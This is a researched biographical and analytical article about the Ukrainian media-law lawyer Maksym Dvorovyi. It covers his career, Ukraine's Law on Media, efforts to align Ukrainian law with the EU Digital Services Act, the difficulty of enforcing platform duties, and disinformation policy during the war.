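# Maksym Dvorovyi, Ukrainian digital-rights lawyer: his career and work

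## Education, early career and Digital Security Lab Ukraine

Maksym Dvorovyi is a Ukrainian lawyer who specialises in media law and digital rights, the branch of human-rights law that deals with expression, privacy and access to information online. He works in Kyiv as Senior Legal Counsel at Digital Security Lab Ukraine (DSLU), a non-governmental organisation for digital security and digital rights. He helped draft the Law on Media, which the Ukrainian parliament passed in December 2022, and has since worked on a law to incorporate the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) into Ukrainian law. He is also a doctoral student at the National University of Kyiv-Mohyla Academy.

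Most public information about his career comes from the short biographies that accompany his articles and conference talks. They are consistent about the posts he has held but give very few dates, so one has to compare the biographies to work out the order of his early jobs.

### Law studies and moot courts

None of these biographies mentions his first law degree, but the best evidence of where he studied points to Kyiv-Mohyla Academy. Its *Moot Court Society 2016 Success* (2016) lists "Max Dvorovyi" as one of four members of the team that won that year's Telders International Law Moot Court Competition. The academy's *The team of Kyiv-Mohyla Department of Law won the national round* (2018) calls the 2016 winners "our law students".

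In a moot court, students write pleadings for both sides of an invented case and then argue them before a panel of judges. The Telders is a European moot court contest in public international law, which governs relations between states. Leiden University (2016) reported that the 39th edition took place in The Hague from 19 to 21 May 2016 and concerned a fictional dispute over an interception at sea. Leiden's own team came second and won the prizes for oral argument on both sides. The Kyiv-Mohyla team had the best overall score, won the prize for the best written pleading for the respondent state and shared the one for the applicant, so its written work probably contributed a lot to its win. Ukraine has won the Telders only twice, in 2016 and 2024, both times with Kyiv-Mohyla students, according to Kyiv-Mohyla Foundation's *June 2024, Issue #2* (2024).

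Dvorovyi stayed involved in moot court competitions after his student days. According to his contributor page at Just Security, an American online law journal, he has organised, judged, competed in and coached for moots including the Telders, Jessup and Price.

In 2025, Dvorovyi coached Kyiv-Mohyla's Jessup team together with Masha Stolbova and Ketevan Bezhanishvili. The Jessup is the largest moot court competition in public international law, and more than 800 teams from over 100 countries took part that year. According to Kyiv-Mohyla Academy's *NaUKMA Law Students Will Represent Ukraine at Jessup in the USA!* (2025), the team won the Ukrainian rounds, held from 31 January to 2 February, against students from five other universities. It then won eight matches in a row at the international rounds in Washington and became the first Ukrainian team to reach a Jessup final, which it lost to Singapore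 Management University.

Kyiv-Mohyla Academy's *Historic Moment for Ukraine at the 2025 Philip C. Jessup International Law* (2025) reports that the students began work in July 2024 and wrote two pleadings of about fifty pages each, for fictional states before a simulated International Court of Justice. The case concerned rival claims to a presidency, the immunity of officials accused of grave human-rights violations, the effect of receding coastlines on maritime zones, and the interpretation of a treaty within a regional organisation.

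The Price, run by the University of Oxford, is closer to Dvorovyi's daily work because its subject is media law. Two organisations that have employed him have helped to stage its regional rounds. The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM) held a round in Kyiv in December 2018 for students from Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania and Belarus. CEDEM (2018) reported that the case concerned limits on online speech and the spread of misinformation during an election. DSLU was a partner in the online round of January 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *North East Europe 2021*. Neither notice mentions Dvorovyi, so his part in those rounds is unknown.

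He later returned to the academy as a doctoral student. *Правове регулювання провайдерів цифрових платформ в Україні* ("Legal regulation of digital platform providers in Ukraine"), a paper from spring 2025, lists him as a first-year student in the department of private law. By March 2026 he was in his second year. His thesis is about how the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies and states adopt them, affects platform regulation in Ukraine.

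### From media reform to parliament

Tech Policy Press' *Maksym Dvorovyi*, the fullest of his biographies, dates his work on Ukrainian media reform from 2015, the earliest date in his career, so he was already working on reform when he competed in The Hague. His reform work covers public service broadcasting, audiovisual and online media, and platforms.

His first known employer was CEDEM, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation that has specialised in media law since 2006 and was called the Media Law Institute until 2016. Its lawyers draft bills and campaign for them, oppose bills that would restrict journalists, and give free legal advice, according to CEDEM's *Media law*. No source gives the dates of Dvorovyi's time there, but DW Akademie's *Leading the way*, a profile from the training arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes his work on broadcast regulation, digital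 rights and the creation of Ukraine's public service broadcaster, which replaced the old state channels. A public broadcaster serves the audience and is supposed to be independent of the government of the day, so its founding law has to settle who appoints its managers and who pays for it.

He also worked at CEDEM on co-regulation, in which the media industry writes and applies its own standards with the backing of a state regulator. In a related job, he coordinated the Independent Media Council, a civil-society body that gave opinions on disputed media cases. The council dates from 2016, according to Just Security's biography of Antonina Cherevko, one of its former heads, so he cannot have started coordinating it before then.

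After working at CEDEM, he became assistant to the chair of the information policy committee of the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament. According to an undated DW Akademie profile, he held this post while also working as a lawyer at DSLU, which campaigns on information policy.

Dvorovyi's profile on CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, describes his parliamentary post as a past position. He joined the site on 14 February 2022, ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The profile also lists an undated internship in the Parliament of Canada and membership of several working groups that drafted Ukrainian legislation, on subjects ranging from the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and video services, to online political advertising.

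At that time he was an Internet of Rights fellow with ARTICLE 19, an international freedom-of-expression organisation. The fellowship brings human-rights advocates into the technical bodies that run the internet, where few digital-rights lawyers take part. One of these bodies is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the domain name system. In his CircleID article, he wrote as a newcomer to ICANN's online meetings and argued that many digital-rights lawyers underestimate the organisation's power to regulate and pay more attention to national governments.

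DSLU remained his main employer during the fellowship. His title there changed from lawyer to legal counsel and then to Senior Legal Counsel, a post he held by the 2025 Jessup final.

### Digital Security Lab Ukraine

DSLU provides practical security help and does legal work, mainly for journalists, human-rights defenders and civic activists. According to *Digital Security Lab Ukraine*, a profile by the Kyiv human-rights organisation Center for Civil Liberties, DSLU's specialists advise people on threats, audit their digital security, help them protect accounts and devices, and explain the principles in plain language at training sessions and webinars. In its legal work, DSLU defends freedom of expression and privacy online, opposes unjustified restrictions and blocking by authorities and corporations, and proposes alternatives that respect human rights.

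All of Dvorovyi's posts at DSLU have been on the legal side, where he specialises in legislation. Legal work deals with threats that users can't remove by improving their own security. A reporter who fears that someone will break into her email needs an audit and better habits, and she can follow that advice herself. But better security won't help if the state orders internet providers to block her website, or a social network deletes her account. Someone has to show that the decision was unlawful or unfair, or get the rule behind it changed, which affects every user in the country.

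Dvorovyi is one of several lawyers at Digital Security Lab Ukraine. Tetiana Avdieieva, a senior lawyer there, sits on the expert committee on artificial intelligence that advises Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Dvorovyi's biographies mention no similar role.

### Outside roles

Dvorovyi also belongs to Ukraine's negotiating group on EU accession, in the fields of media and digital transformation. *Maksym Dvorovyi*, a speaker biography from a 2025 conference held by the Danish media-development organisation International Media Support, links this role to his drafting of the Ukrainian law on the DSA. It also covers his legal support for the Commission on Journalism Ethics, the Ukrainian media's self-regulatory body. He has consulted independently several times for UNESCO, for the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), a research centre in Washington, and for the Council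 of Europe, a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU.

One of Dvorovyi's consultancies resulted in the Council of Europe's *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (11 February 2025), which examines a bill on citizens' right to reliable information and on information security. In his second academic paper, *Захист прав користувачів цифрових платформ державою* (2026; "State protection of the rights of digital platform users"), Dvorovyi credits the opinion to D. Banisar and himself.

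These roles overlap. Dvorovyi helps to draft Ukraine's platform law, takes part in the negotiations that require it, reviews bills in the same field for an international organisation and studies the subject for a doctorate. His papers benefit from this inside knowledge, but his involvement means they are not detached assessments.

### Candidate countries, directives and regulations

Ukraine became a candidate for EU membership in June 2022. To join, a candidate needs stable democratic institutions, a working market economy and the capacity to take on the obligations of membership. For lawyers, the last condition means changing the country's law to match EU law before it joins, a process called alignment or approximation. A candidate has no vote on the EU rules it adopts. Negotiators divide EU law into chapters, one of which covers digital transformation and media, and the European Commission,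 the EU's executive, reports every year on each candidate's progress.

Some of Ukraine's obligations predate its candidacy and come from its association agreement with the EU, which parliament ratified in September 2014. Dvorovyi notes in his 2026 paper that neither the agreement nor its annexes mention the DSA. Ukraine's commitment to the DSA comes from a rule-of-law roadmap that the government approved in May 2025 as part of the accession process. Under the roadmap, Ukraine was to draft and adopt a law aligned with the DSA in the last quarter of 2026. Dvorovyi considers this timetable fairly quick, given the problems the drafters have to solve.

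Many of those problems arise from the difference between the two main kinds of EU legislation. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve but lets them choose how. Each parliament then passes its own law, a step called transposition. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies must obey it even if their national parliament has passed no law.

Neither instrument binds a candidate country the way it binds a member state, so Ukraine has to write both into national law. For a directive, member states have already done much the same. For example, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive has placed duties on video-sharing platforms since its 2018 revision, and Dvorovyi's 2025 paper traces those duties into Article 28 of Ukraine's Law on Media.

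A regulation is harder to transfer, because its text often presupposes institutions that countries outside the EU lack. The DSA, a regulation, lets the European Commission penalise the largest platforms. Ukraine's parliament can copy the duties that the DSA places on those platforms, but it cannot order the Commission to enforce them in Ukraine. Dvorovyi concludes that Ukraine cannot simply apply the DSA's mechanisms, which were built for the EU's single digital market. The drafters must decide which authority would replace the Commission, and what it could do if a foreign platform ignored it.

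## Platform duties and the alignment of Ukrainian law with the EU

Dvorovyi's most concise account of his field is his seven-page 2025 paper, which is mostly a history. For years the law barely regulated digital platforms. The EU then gave them duties towards their users, and Ukraine has adopted some of those duties and promised to adopt the rest. On the last page he raises the enforcement problem that is the main subject of his 2026 paper.

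### From immunity to due diligence

American and European lawmakers decided early on to protect platforms from being liable for every unlawful post they host, the way a newspaper is liable for what it prints. As Dvorovyi describes this protection, a provider is immune unless someone notifies it of unlawful content and it fails to react in time. The EU's e-commerce directive of 2000 contains this rule, and Ukraine adopted a version of it in its 2015 Law on Electronic Commerce. His description fits American law less accurately, because the statute he cites, Section 230, generally protects a platform even after a complaint.

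According to Dvorovyi, a series of events in the mid-2010s discredited this hands-off approach. His example is Myanmar, where Facebook's weak moderation implicated the company in possible international crimes against the Rohingya in 2017. He treats such failures partly as a contract problem, because platforms do not reliably honor their agreements with users. The remedy he describes is therefore a law that tells platforms what their terms of service must offer, including ways for users to complain. He traces the idea to the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights and to Council of Europe recommendations.

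Lawyers call these due-diligence duties. They require a platform to run fair and transparent procedures. They are separate from liability for a particular post, and whether a platform meets them does not depend on whether it judges each post correctly.

Dvorovyi identifies Article 28b of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive as the first EU provision to impose such duties on a class of platforms. It requires video-sharing services such as YouTube and TikTok to protect children from harmful material, to protect everyone from incitement to violence or hatred, terrorist content and child sexual abuse material, and to follow advertising rules. The directive lists measures for doing this, including clear terms of use, tools for reporting content, age checks, parental controls and a complaints procedure. A service's obligations depend on its size and nature.

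### The Law on Media and its critics

Ukraine's version of these duties is in Article 23 of the Law on Media, according to both the Council of Europe opinion by Banisar and Dvorovyi and *Media law update information sharing platforms and video sharing platforms*, a guide on the legal-news site Mondaq. The 2025 paper cites Article 28, apparently by mistake, perhaps through confusion with Article 28b of the directive.

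Few companies have to comply. According to Mondaq, a platform can fall under Ukrainian law through a parent company or subsidiary in Ukraine, but a subsidiary there generally doesn't count if the group already has an established business in the EU. This excludes the services that most Ukrainians use. On 11 February 2025, Banisar and Dvorovyi wrote that Ukraine had no video-sharing platform under its jurisdiction. Nine days later, the media regulator, the National Council of Television and Radio Broadcasting, registered the first three. All were Ukrainian entities, according to *Legal Opinion On the Draft Law of Ukraine "On Amending Certain Laws"* (2025), which Dvorovyi's DSLU colleague Avdieieva wrote as a Council of Europe consultant. Dvorovyi expected the registrations to show how the new duties work in practice, but they can show little about how a global company would respond.

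The law also recognises a wider category, "information-sharing platforms", which includes social networks, but it places no direct duties on these platforms. The National Council may negotiate memorandums with them and ask them to restrict particular content in Ukraine, but it cannot compel them.

On 1 December 2022, twelve days before parliament passed the Law on Media, Dvorovyi asked the chair of its information policy committee to let a deputy speak because the latest table of amendments contained an error, according to the meeting's transcript. He complained that they had already discussed it "a million times". The timing suggests that the amendments were to the Law on Media.

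According to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, critics objected in particular that the law gave a legal basis to Rada, a state-run parliamentary television channel outside the public broadcaster, and that it increased the National Council's powers, especially over online media. Olha Herasymiuk of the National Council showed why these powers caused concern when she told Interfax-Ukraine that the law's content restrictions apply to everyone, registered or not, and that the regulator may contact a platform about a blogger who breaks them.

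CEDEM, Dvorovyi's former employer, defended the reform as the first major update of media legislation since 1991–1993, saying it repealed some "completely undemocratic" laws and set more balanced rules for the market. That is a good argument for replacing the old laws, though a critic could accept it and still object to the regulator's powers online. The lack of any sanction against foreign platforms limits the danger in their case. In the opinion he wrote with Banisar, Dvorovyi acknowledges that some of the law's content restrictions need close study for compatibility with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression.

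### How the DSA grades its duties

The Digital Services Act extends due diligence to far more companies. It relies on other EU laws and national laws to define illegal content, whereas the directive lists categories. Its duties are cumulative, so a large social network has to meet the requirements in every row of this table.

| Type of service | Main duties, with DSA articles |
|---|---|
| All intermediaries, including internet access providers | A contact point for users (12); terms that explain restrictions and moderation (14); transparency reports (15) |
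| Hosting services | A tool for reporting illegal content (16); reasons for each restriction (17) |
| Online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces | An internal complaints system (20); out-of-court dispute settlement (21); measures against repeated misuse (23); no manipulative design (25); transparent advertising (26) and recommendations (27) |
| Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks (34–35); independent audits (37); advertising archives (39); data access for researchers (40) |

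Small companies are exempt from many of the platform duties, while the largest services must examine the harm they may do to society. Wahlqvist, Dvorovyi and Shengelia defended this requirement in *Risk Assessment a Good Practice for Curbing Disinformation?* (2025).

In his 2026 paper, Dvorovyi argues that the DSA's main purpose is to give users more control over their own experience. He writes that users should turn to a regulator only when a platform doesn't give them the means to protect their rights or make an informed choice.

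### An illustration: a deleted post in Kyiv

If Facebook deletes a Kyiv resident's post about damage in her neighbourhood and tells her only that it broke the rules, Article 23 of the Law on Media doesn't help her, because Facebook is outside Ukrainian jurisdiction. Even on a registered Ukrainian video site, the article's tools would mainly serve people who want content removed rather than restored.

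Ukraine also has a 2023 law on digital content and services. According to the Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, it lets consumers demand a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract when a service is faulty. Those remedies suit a broken app better than a deleted post on a free social network. A user whose post Facebook deletes can use its appeal form, if it offers her one, or try to sue a foreign company over its contract with her.

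If she were in Warsaw, the DSA would give her three further steps:

- **Reasons (Article 17).** Facebook must tell her which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision.
- **A complaint (Article 20).** For at least six months she can complain to Facebook free of charge. Software alone can't decide the complaint, and Facebook must reverse the decision if she shows that it was wrong.
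- **An outside review (Article 21).** She can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Facebook must engage with it in good faith and pay its fees if she wins, but the body's decision doesn't bind the company. She can still go to court.

These rights don't guarantee that the post will be restored, since Facebook still writes its own rules, but she would know what she was accused of and could get a second opinion on the decision. The DSA protects people established or located in the EU, whatever their nationality, so a Ukrainian refugee in Warsaw has these rights but loses them for posts she makes after moving back to Ukraine.

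### When a platform ignores the state

Even if parliament copied all three articles into Ukrainian law, foreign platforms might ignore them. In his 2025 paper, Dvorovyi warns that when repressive countries or those with unattractive markets have tried to regulate platforms, the companies have refused to comply and left large fines unpaid. He cites a BBC report that Russia had fined Google more money than exists in the world. Russia is a poor comparison, because a company has good reason to defy a repressive government's orders but much less reason to deny a user an explanation.

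Banisar and Dvorovyi report that when Ukraine's National Council approached foreign platforms, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, referred it to their own terms for government requests and declined any form of co-regulation. Telegram didn't reply. By February 2025 the regulator had signed no memorandum with a foreign platform.

The 2026 paper explains why the EU is in a stronger position. A platform based outside the EU must appoint a legal representative in one member state, and that state's regulator supervises it for the whole Union, alongside the Commission if the platform is one of the largest. A company therefore avoids separate proceedings in 27 countries, and Dvorovyi credits this design for the lack of active resistance from American technology companies until Donald Trump's election in 2024. The size of the EU market and fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover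 must also matter.

Other candidate countries have the same difficulty. The Bosnian organisation Zašto ne has proposed limiting national regulation of the largest platforms in the Western Balkans. Zašto ne and Serbian researchers have also suggested a regional approach, possibly with one legal representative for several countries. Dvorovyi says that Ukraine can't borrow this idea, but he doesn't explain why it couldn't try something similar with Moldova, another candidate that is drafting a DSA-style law.

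In one of the main scenarios he considers, Ukraine would regulate the largest platforms itself, in place of the European Commission. If a platform refused to cooperate, blocking it might be the only measure left. This would stop the unlawful posts, but users would also lose lawful posts, their archives and their correspondence, and businesses would lose customers. Users could end up with fewer rights than they had before the law that was meant to protect them.

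In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state must justify blocking an entire website separately from any order against particular illegal material on it. The DSA permits restrictions on access to a service only temporarily and in exceptional cases.

The bill that Banisar and Dvorovyi reviewed in February 2025 exceeded these limits. Failing to remove two items, or having a single paying subscriber with Russian citizenship, could be enough to start the blocking procedure against a platform. Internet providers would then have three days to cut off access. The bill also banned related software on devices used for official work, so a dispute over two YouTube videos might deprive civil servants of every Google service and perhaps even of Android phones. Banisar and Dvorovyi advised parliament to consider sanctions against Telegram's owner instead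 if Telegram was the real target.

An earlier bill, No. 11115, proposed fines but no direct power to block. Avdieieva found that fines are compatible with international standards in principle but hard to impose on companies outside Ukrainian jurisdiction, which include most large platforms.

### The Brussels effect

Dvorovyi's thesis is about the "Brussels effect", a term that Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined in 2012. She argues that companies apply EU rules worldwide when the EU has a large market, capable regulators and strict rules, when the customers it protects can't easily move elsewhere, and when following a single standard is cheaper than treating regions differently.

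Platforms meet the last condition only in part. Once Facebook has built a complaints form for users in the EU, it can offer the same form in Kyiv at little cost. Paying for outside reviews and answering to a regulator cost more, and a company that knows where its users are can limit both to the EU. Banisar and Dvorovyi found that Meta, Telegram and Google had already said they would not deal with authorities outside the EU. The Kyiv resident may therefore receive a better explanation because of EU law, but nobody in Ukraine can require a platform to provide one.

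Ukraine is copying the EU's rules mainly because EU membership requires it, whereas Bradford's theory of the "Brussels effect" is about market forces. Neither of Dvorovyi's papers uses that term, but the enforcement problem he describes suggests that the text of the DSA spreads much more easily than the power to enforce it.

### The draft Ukrainian law

The Ministry of Digital Transformation leads the work on Ukraine's version of the DSA. It sent a draft to the European Commission in 2024, according to Avdieieva and CEE Legal Matters' *Ukraine*, an article by a Baker McKenzie lawyer. Dvorovyi helped draft the law, according to his conference biography, but neither Avdieieva nor the article describes his contribution, so it is unclear which provisions he worked on.

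The law has fallen behind the roadmap's target of late 2026. On 30 June 2026 Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, gave parliament's digital transformation committee a new target of December 2027 or January 2028. According to the committee's transcript, he called the dates indicative and the law one of the difficult ones. At that point, the new law on intermediary services was still only planned.

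The government also wants a single digital regulator. A participant at the same meeting said the plan was to build it on the existing telecommunications regulator and add the DSA functions. Kachka acknowledged that the EU doesn't require a single body. In his 2026 paper, Dvorovyi had warned that the telecommunications and media regulators lacked the money and staff for their current work, and that new powers could make them less effective. A merger wouldn't solve that unless the new body received a larger budget.

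Officials also disagree about what the DSA requires. The parliamentary Research Service recommends a new version of the 2023 digital services law, with stronger requirements for platforms to monitor and remove content. But the DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Banisar and Dvorovyi, by contrast, argue that a platform must respond to an official order against illegal content but may leave the post up if it disagrees. The DSA requires only a response, but it leaves enforcement of the order to national law, so a platform that refuses could still face penalties.

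### What candidates should do before joining

Dvorovyi has also worked on the period before accession as a member of the High-Level Expert Group for Resilience Building in Eastern Europe, which International Media Support (IMS) coordinates. The group writes its texts collectively, and the first states that members don't necessarily agree on every point, so none of the proposals can be attributed to him alone.

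That text, IMS's *Recommendations for Moldovan and Ukrainian legislators and regulators for mitigating systemic risk* (2025), advises against copying the whole DSA everywhere. It says a country should first check whether its authorities could enforce each provision and whether a government could abuse it. The group wants future regulators to be independent of both ministers and platforms. It also suggests they sign cooperation agreements with their EU counterparts, starting with Ireland and the Netherlands, where most of the largest platforms are registered. It cites the Commission's 2024 arrangements with the Australian and British online regulators as precedents. Such agreements would help Ukraine share evidence but wouldn't let it penalise anyone.

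In March 2026 the Commission told candidate countries that they did not have to adopt laws that fully copy the DSA before accession, but should aim for "operational readiness" by mapping digital services, informing the public, commissioning studies and planning their institutions. *Operational Readiness for DSA Alignment* (Rud, Burdiak and colleagues, 2026), a checklist by fifteen contributors including Dvorovyi, objects that the Commission never specified what results would count as readiness. Each country was working out its own interpretation.

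The checklist proposes twelve elements. The first is a designated Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises and coordinates the application of the DSA, and the second is its independence, with its own budget and protection against arbitrary dismissal. Other elements include:

- national definitions of illegal content that meet human-rights standards;
- a public map of the digital services on the market, including foreign ones;
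- at least one dispute-settlement body, and one "trusted flagger" whose reports platforms would handle first, identified or in the process of certification;
- working contacts with the Commission and regulators in EU countries.

The element most relevant to Dvorovyi's enforcement problem is a law that sets up the institutions now but delays the substantive duties until accession. By then the Commission could act against the largest platforms, so Ukraine wouldn't need to threaten to block them. Rud and colleagues hope that certified bodies could begin formal work with platforms earlier, but until Ukraine joins, the DSA doesn't require platforms to cooperate with bodies that only Ukraine has certified.

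Kachka prefers to go further. He told the parliamentary committee in June 2026 that Ukraine should aim for full alignment in the digital field, because it could close this part of the negotiations quickly. The two approaches are compatible if parliament passes the full text and delays the duties. Users such as the Kyiv resident would then have to wait until Ukraine joined the EU for the right to be given reasons, to complain and to get an outside review.

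## Freedom of expression, disinformation and war

Since Russia's full-scale invasion, Dvorovyi has written about how a democracy can limit hostile propaganda without giving its government a tool for censorship. He wrote most of this work with others, and its fullest argument, from 2025, is a defence of systemic risk assessment.

### The Just Security articles

It is unclear whether Dvorovyi had any part in *Ukrainian Journalists Are Winning the “Information War” Russia Is Waging Against Ukraine*, which Just Security published in spring 2022. His contributor page there doesn't list the article. However, one co-author was a "Nick" who worked at CIMA, presumably Nick Benequista, with whom Dvorovyi wrote for the same journal a year later.

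Most of the article is an appeal for help. At least seven journalists had died since the invasion began, and others needed protective equipment, digital security and, above all, money for salaries. The article also calls for donors to raise the media's share of development aid worldwide from 0.3% to 1%.

They also wanted to change a view of free expression that emphasises "free and unrestricted online speech" and, in their opinion, lets disinformation flourish. They argued that the world should treat massive, coordinated disinformation campaigns as acts of aggression, even when they contain no direct call to violence. They did not say what legal restrictions should follow, which is a serious gap because a government allowed to treat falsehood as aggression can justify a very wide range of bans.

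Dvorovyi certainly co-wrote the second article, which his contributor page dates to 30 March 2023 and credits to him, Antonina Cherevko and Benequista. In Just Security's *Summit for Democracy*, they present Ukraine's Law on Media as an attempt to balance free expression against the need to counter Russia's "propaganda for war", which Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already prohibits.

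They especially emphasise the law's system of co-regulation. Each part of the media industry can write a code that interprets the law's content prohibitions, and can appoint independent experts to review complaints. If the regulator overrules the experts, the outlet can go to court and use their opinion in its favour. The authors acknowledge that the president appoints half of the regulator's members, a weakness that parliament can't fix under martial law because it can't amend the constitution. They rely on civil society to watch the regulator in the meantime. Dvorovyi had helped to draft the law, so he was partly assessing his own work.

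The article also contains figures that make the Law on Media look less adequate. In seven years, the proportion of Ukrainians who got their news from television had fallen from 85% to 36%, while three quarters now used social networks, on which the law placed no direct duties. The article predicted that the "telemarathon", a government-supported scheme in which the main channels shared the same news programming, would fade away for lack of viewers.

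### The argument of May 2025

On 26 May 2025, Wahlqvist and colleagues turned to those networks. The European Commission had just held a workshop on systemic risks for more than 200 participants, and the article defends the DSA's approach to them. Its argument has four premises:

1. A law against disinformation has to define what counts as false or harmful. Such definitions are subjective, and many of these laws have suppressed legitimate speech by accident.
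2. Governments can also abuse them on purpose. Under Russia's 2022 "fake news" law, anyone who contradicts the official account of the invasion risks up to 15 years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights has found a violation of freedom of expression.
3. The DSA regulates a platform's systems and processes instead. The Commission supervises the largest platforms but cannot draw up new content rules for them.
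4. Candidate countries have to align with the DSA anyway if they want to join the EU.

The authors conclude that these countries should build their policy on risk assessment rather than on bans.

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess at least once a year how their design, algorithms and use could cause harm. The assessment covers the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, and effects on elections, civic discourse, public security, health, children and gender-based violence. Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. For example, if a recommendation system keeps promoting videos with fabricated battlefield reports, the company might change how the system ranks videos or stop paying the people who make the fabricated ones. It can do this without waiting for a court to rule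 on each video.

The Russian law is the article's most vivid evidence, but it does little to distinguish the two models. A government willing to jail people for calling the war a war would probably use another law if it didn't have this one. The first premise matters more because it also concerns democracies, but the article gives no example from one. The third premise does not rule out a ban, because the DSA leaves the definition of illegal content to other laws. A country could introduce risk assessments and still keep a "fake news" law.

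Ukraine's Law on Media itself prohibits some content. Dvorovyi can consistently defend both laws if the prohibitions stay narrow, as a ban on propaganda for war could, and risk assessment handles the vaguer problem of falsehood. The 2025 article doesn't make this distinction.

The article is also advocacy by people already committed to the model. Wahlqvist facilitates the IMS expert group that Dvorovyi belongs to. In *My journey with the EU Digital Services Act*, Wahlqvist writes that the group took the DSA as its inspiration for Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine because the act focuses on patterns and trends instead of isolated incidents.

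### Conditions and hard cases

Wahlqvist, Dvorovyi and Shengelia make their support conditional on adequate rule-of-law safeguards in each country, full and open reporting by the companies, and access to the relevant data for researchers and civil society. Because each company assesses itself, outsiders need that data to judge whether an assessment is thorough. Participants at the Commission's workshop complained repeatedly about the lack of access, and some organisations were considering boycotting meetings with the companies until the companies handed over their evidence.

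Georgia does not meet the first condition. The authors describe it as a country moving towards authoritarianism, where a law modelled on the DSA could easily become a tool for censorship. They therefore suggest that Georgian campaigners use the DSA itself. If campaigners can show that information risks outside the EU create a systemic risk inside it, the largest platforms would have to respond.

This concession limits the argument more than the authors admit. The DSA guards against improvised censorship partly by dividing power, since the Commission enforces duties but other bodies decide what is illegal. In a national copy, one parliamentary majority might both write the content rules and choose the regulator. The Georgian alternative is also uncertain, because a platform could try to meet its duty by protecting only users in the EU.

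The 2025 article counts Ukraine among the EU's "more democratic" neighbours, but in his 2026 paper Dvorovyi says the Western Balkan debate about fragile institutions is also relevant to Ukraine, because martial law permits additional restrictions on human rights.

The second hard case concerns the companies. Wahlqvist and colleagues cite a finding by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, that platforms had cut the number of measures they committed to in the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation by almost a third. Because the code is voluntary, the cuts are a good reason to want binding duties too. But Article 35 leaves the choice of measures largely to the company. To challenge that choice, the Commission has to show that the measures are inadequate, which requires data that critics say is missing. The number of abandoned commitments is also a poor measure of how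 much they had achieved.

American critics object to the method itself. Staff of the US House Judiciary Committee accused Europe of a "decade-long campaign to censor the global internet" in the title of a February 2026 report, which Dvorovyi's paper cites. The accusation has some basis in the wording of Article 34. "Civic discourse" includes much lawful speech, and a company that fears a large fine may remove lawful posts to be safe. Users would find such censorship hard to challenge in court because no official had ordered it.

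The best reply is that the DSA treats damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that removes too much also fails in its duty. Platforms can often reduce a risk without deleting anything, by closing networks of fake accounts or changing their advertising rules. This answers the charge that the DSA requires censorship, but not the worry about incentives, because everyone, including the regulator, can see a false post that stays online, while few people notice when a lawful one disappears.

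### A video from Kherson

Ukrainian media have experienced excessive moderation. Russian forces occupied the southern city of Kherson on 1 March 2022, and the Ukrainian army liberated it on 11 November. That month, the news agency RBC-Ukraine posted a Facebook video of children peacefully meeting soldiers of Ukraine's Azov regiment. After allegedly Russian users reported the video, Facebook reduced the visibility of this and other content on the agency's page, citing its community standards, according to IMS's *Cases and Research from the War in Ukraine* (2025).

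RBC-Ukraine appealed and asked its readers to do the same. On 19 January 2023, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Meta, Facebook's owner, would no longer block content about Azov. The problem was therefore probably Meta's general policy on the regiment, not anything the children or soldiers did in the video. Under that policy, hostile users could get content about Azov blocked by reporting it.

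In June 2023, automated moderation on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube removed videos in which the journalist Ihor Zakharenko had documented the aftermath of Russian attacks on civilians near Kyiv. The videos were deleted shortly after he uploaded them, although Meta and YouTube said that war footage could stay up if it served the public interest. The filters detected violence but could not recognise possible evidence of war crimes.

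Platforms also spread material that they had tried to keep out. In summer 2023, the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua monitored the YouTube recommendations of 205 volunteers. After one user watched a pro-Russian blogger, YouTube recommended more such videos, including interviews with the American commentator Scott Ritter, whose own accounts YouTube had closed. This is better evidence for Dvorovyi's 2025 argument than the Russian law is, because YouTube was recommending a speaker it had already banned.

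IMS's *Guide for Risk Management* (2025) suggests how companies could prepare for such failures. It ranks ten risks from the war and rates the wrongful restriction of legitimate war content high for both impact and priority. It advises companies to set up a team with local experts before a crisis and to compile a list of verified local media and fact-checkers whose appeals they would handle quickly. RBC-Ukraine might then have reached someone who understood the Kherson video, but the list would not help an ordinary resident who posted the same scene.

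The guide is only advice. It names none of the experts who worked on it and mentions DSLU only as a possible partner for companies, so it offers no evidence that Dvorovyi took part. The DSA's crisis procedure, in Article 36, is binding. The Commission can use it to require the largest platforms to act against a serious threat, but only if the threat affects public security or health in the EU, which Ukraine has yet to join.

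### Telegram

Telegram is the hardest case for an approach that depends on platforms cooperating. In the Council of Europe opinion of February 2025, Banisar and Dvorovyi cited a survey in which 73% of Ukrainians used it as their main source of news. They also pointed to "considerable evidence" of links to Russia through its ownership, handling of personal data and lack of moderation. They added that other platforms had also moderated content about the war badly.

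They agreed that the danger was real but rejected the remedy in the bill they were reviewing, which would have created a right to "reliable" information and obliged everyone to verify what they share. They wrote that international law does not generally recognise such a right and that someone would have to decide which information was reliable. They considered the duty to verify contrary to established law on freedom of expression. Their objection closely resembles the first premise of the article that Dvorovyi co-wrote three months later. They also thought wartime legislation should be narrowly targeted, and noted that the bill regulated platforms in general although its drafters justified it mainly by the threat from Telegram.

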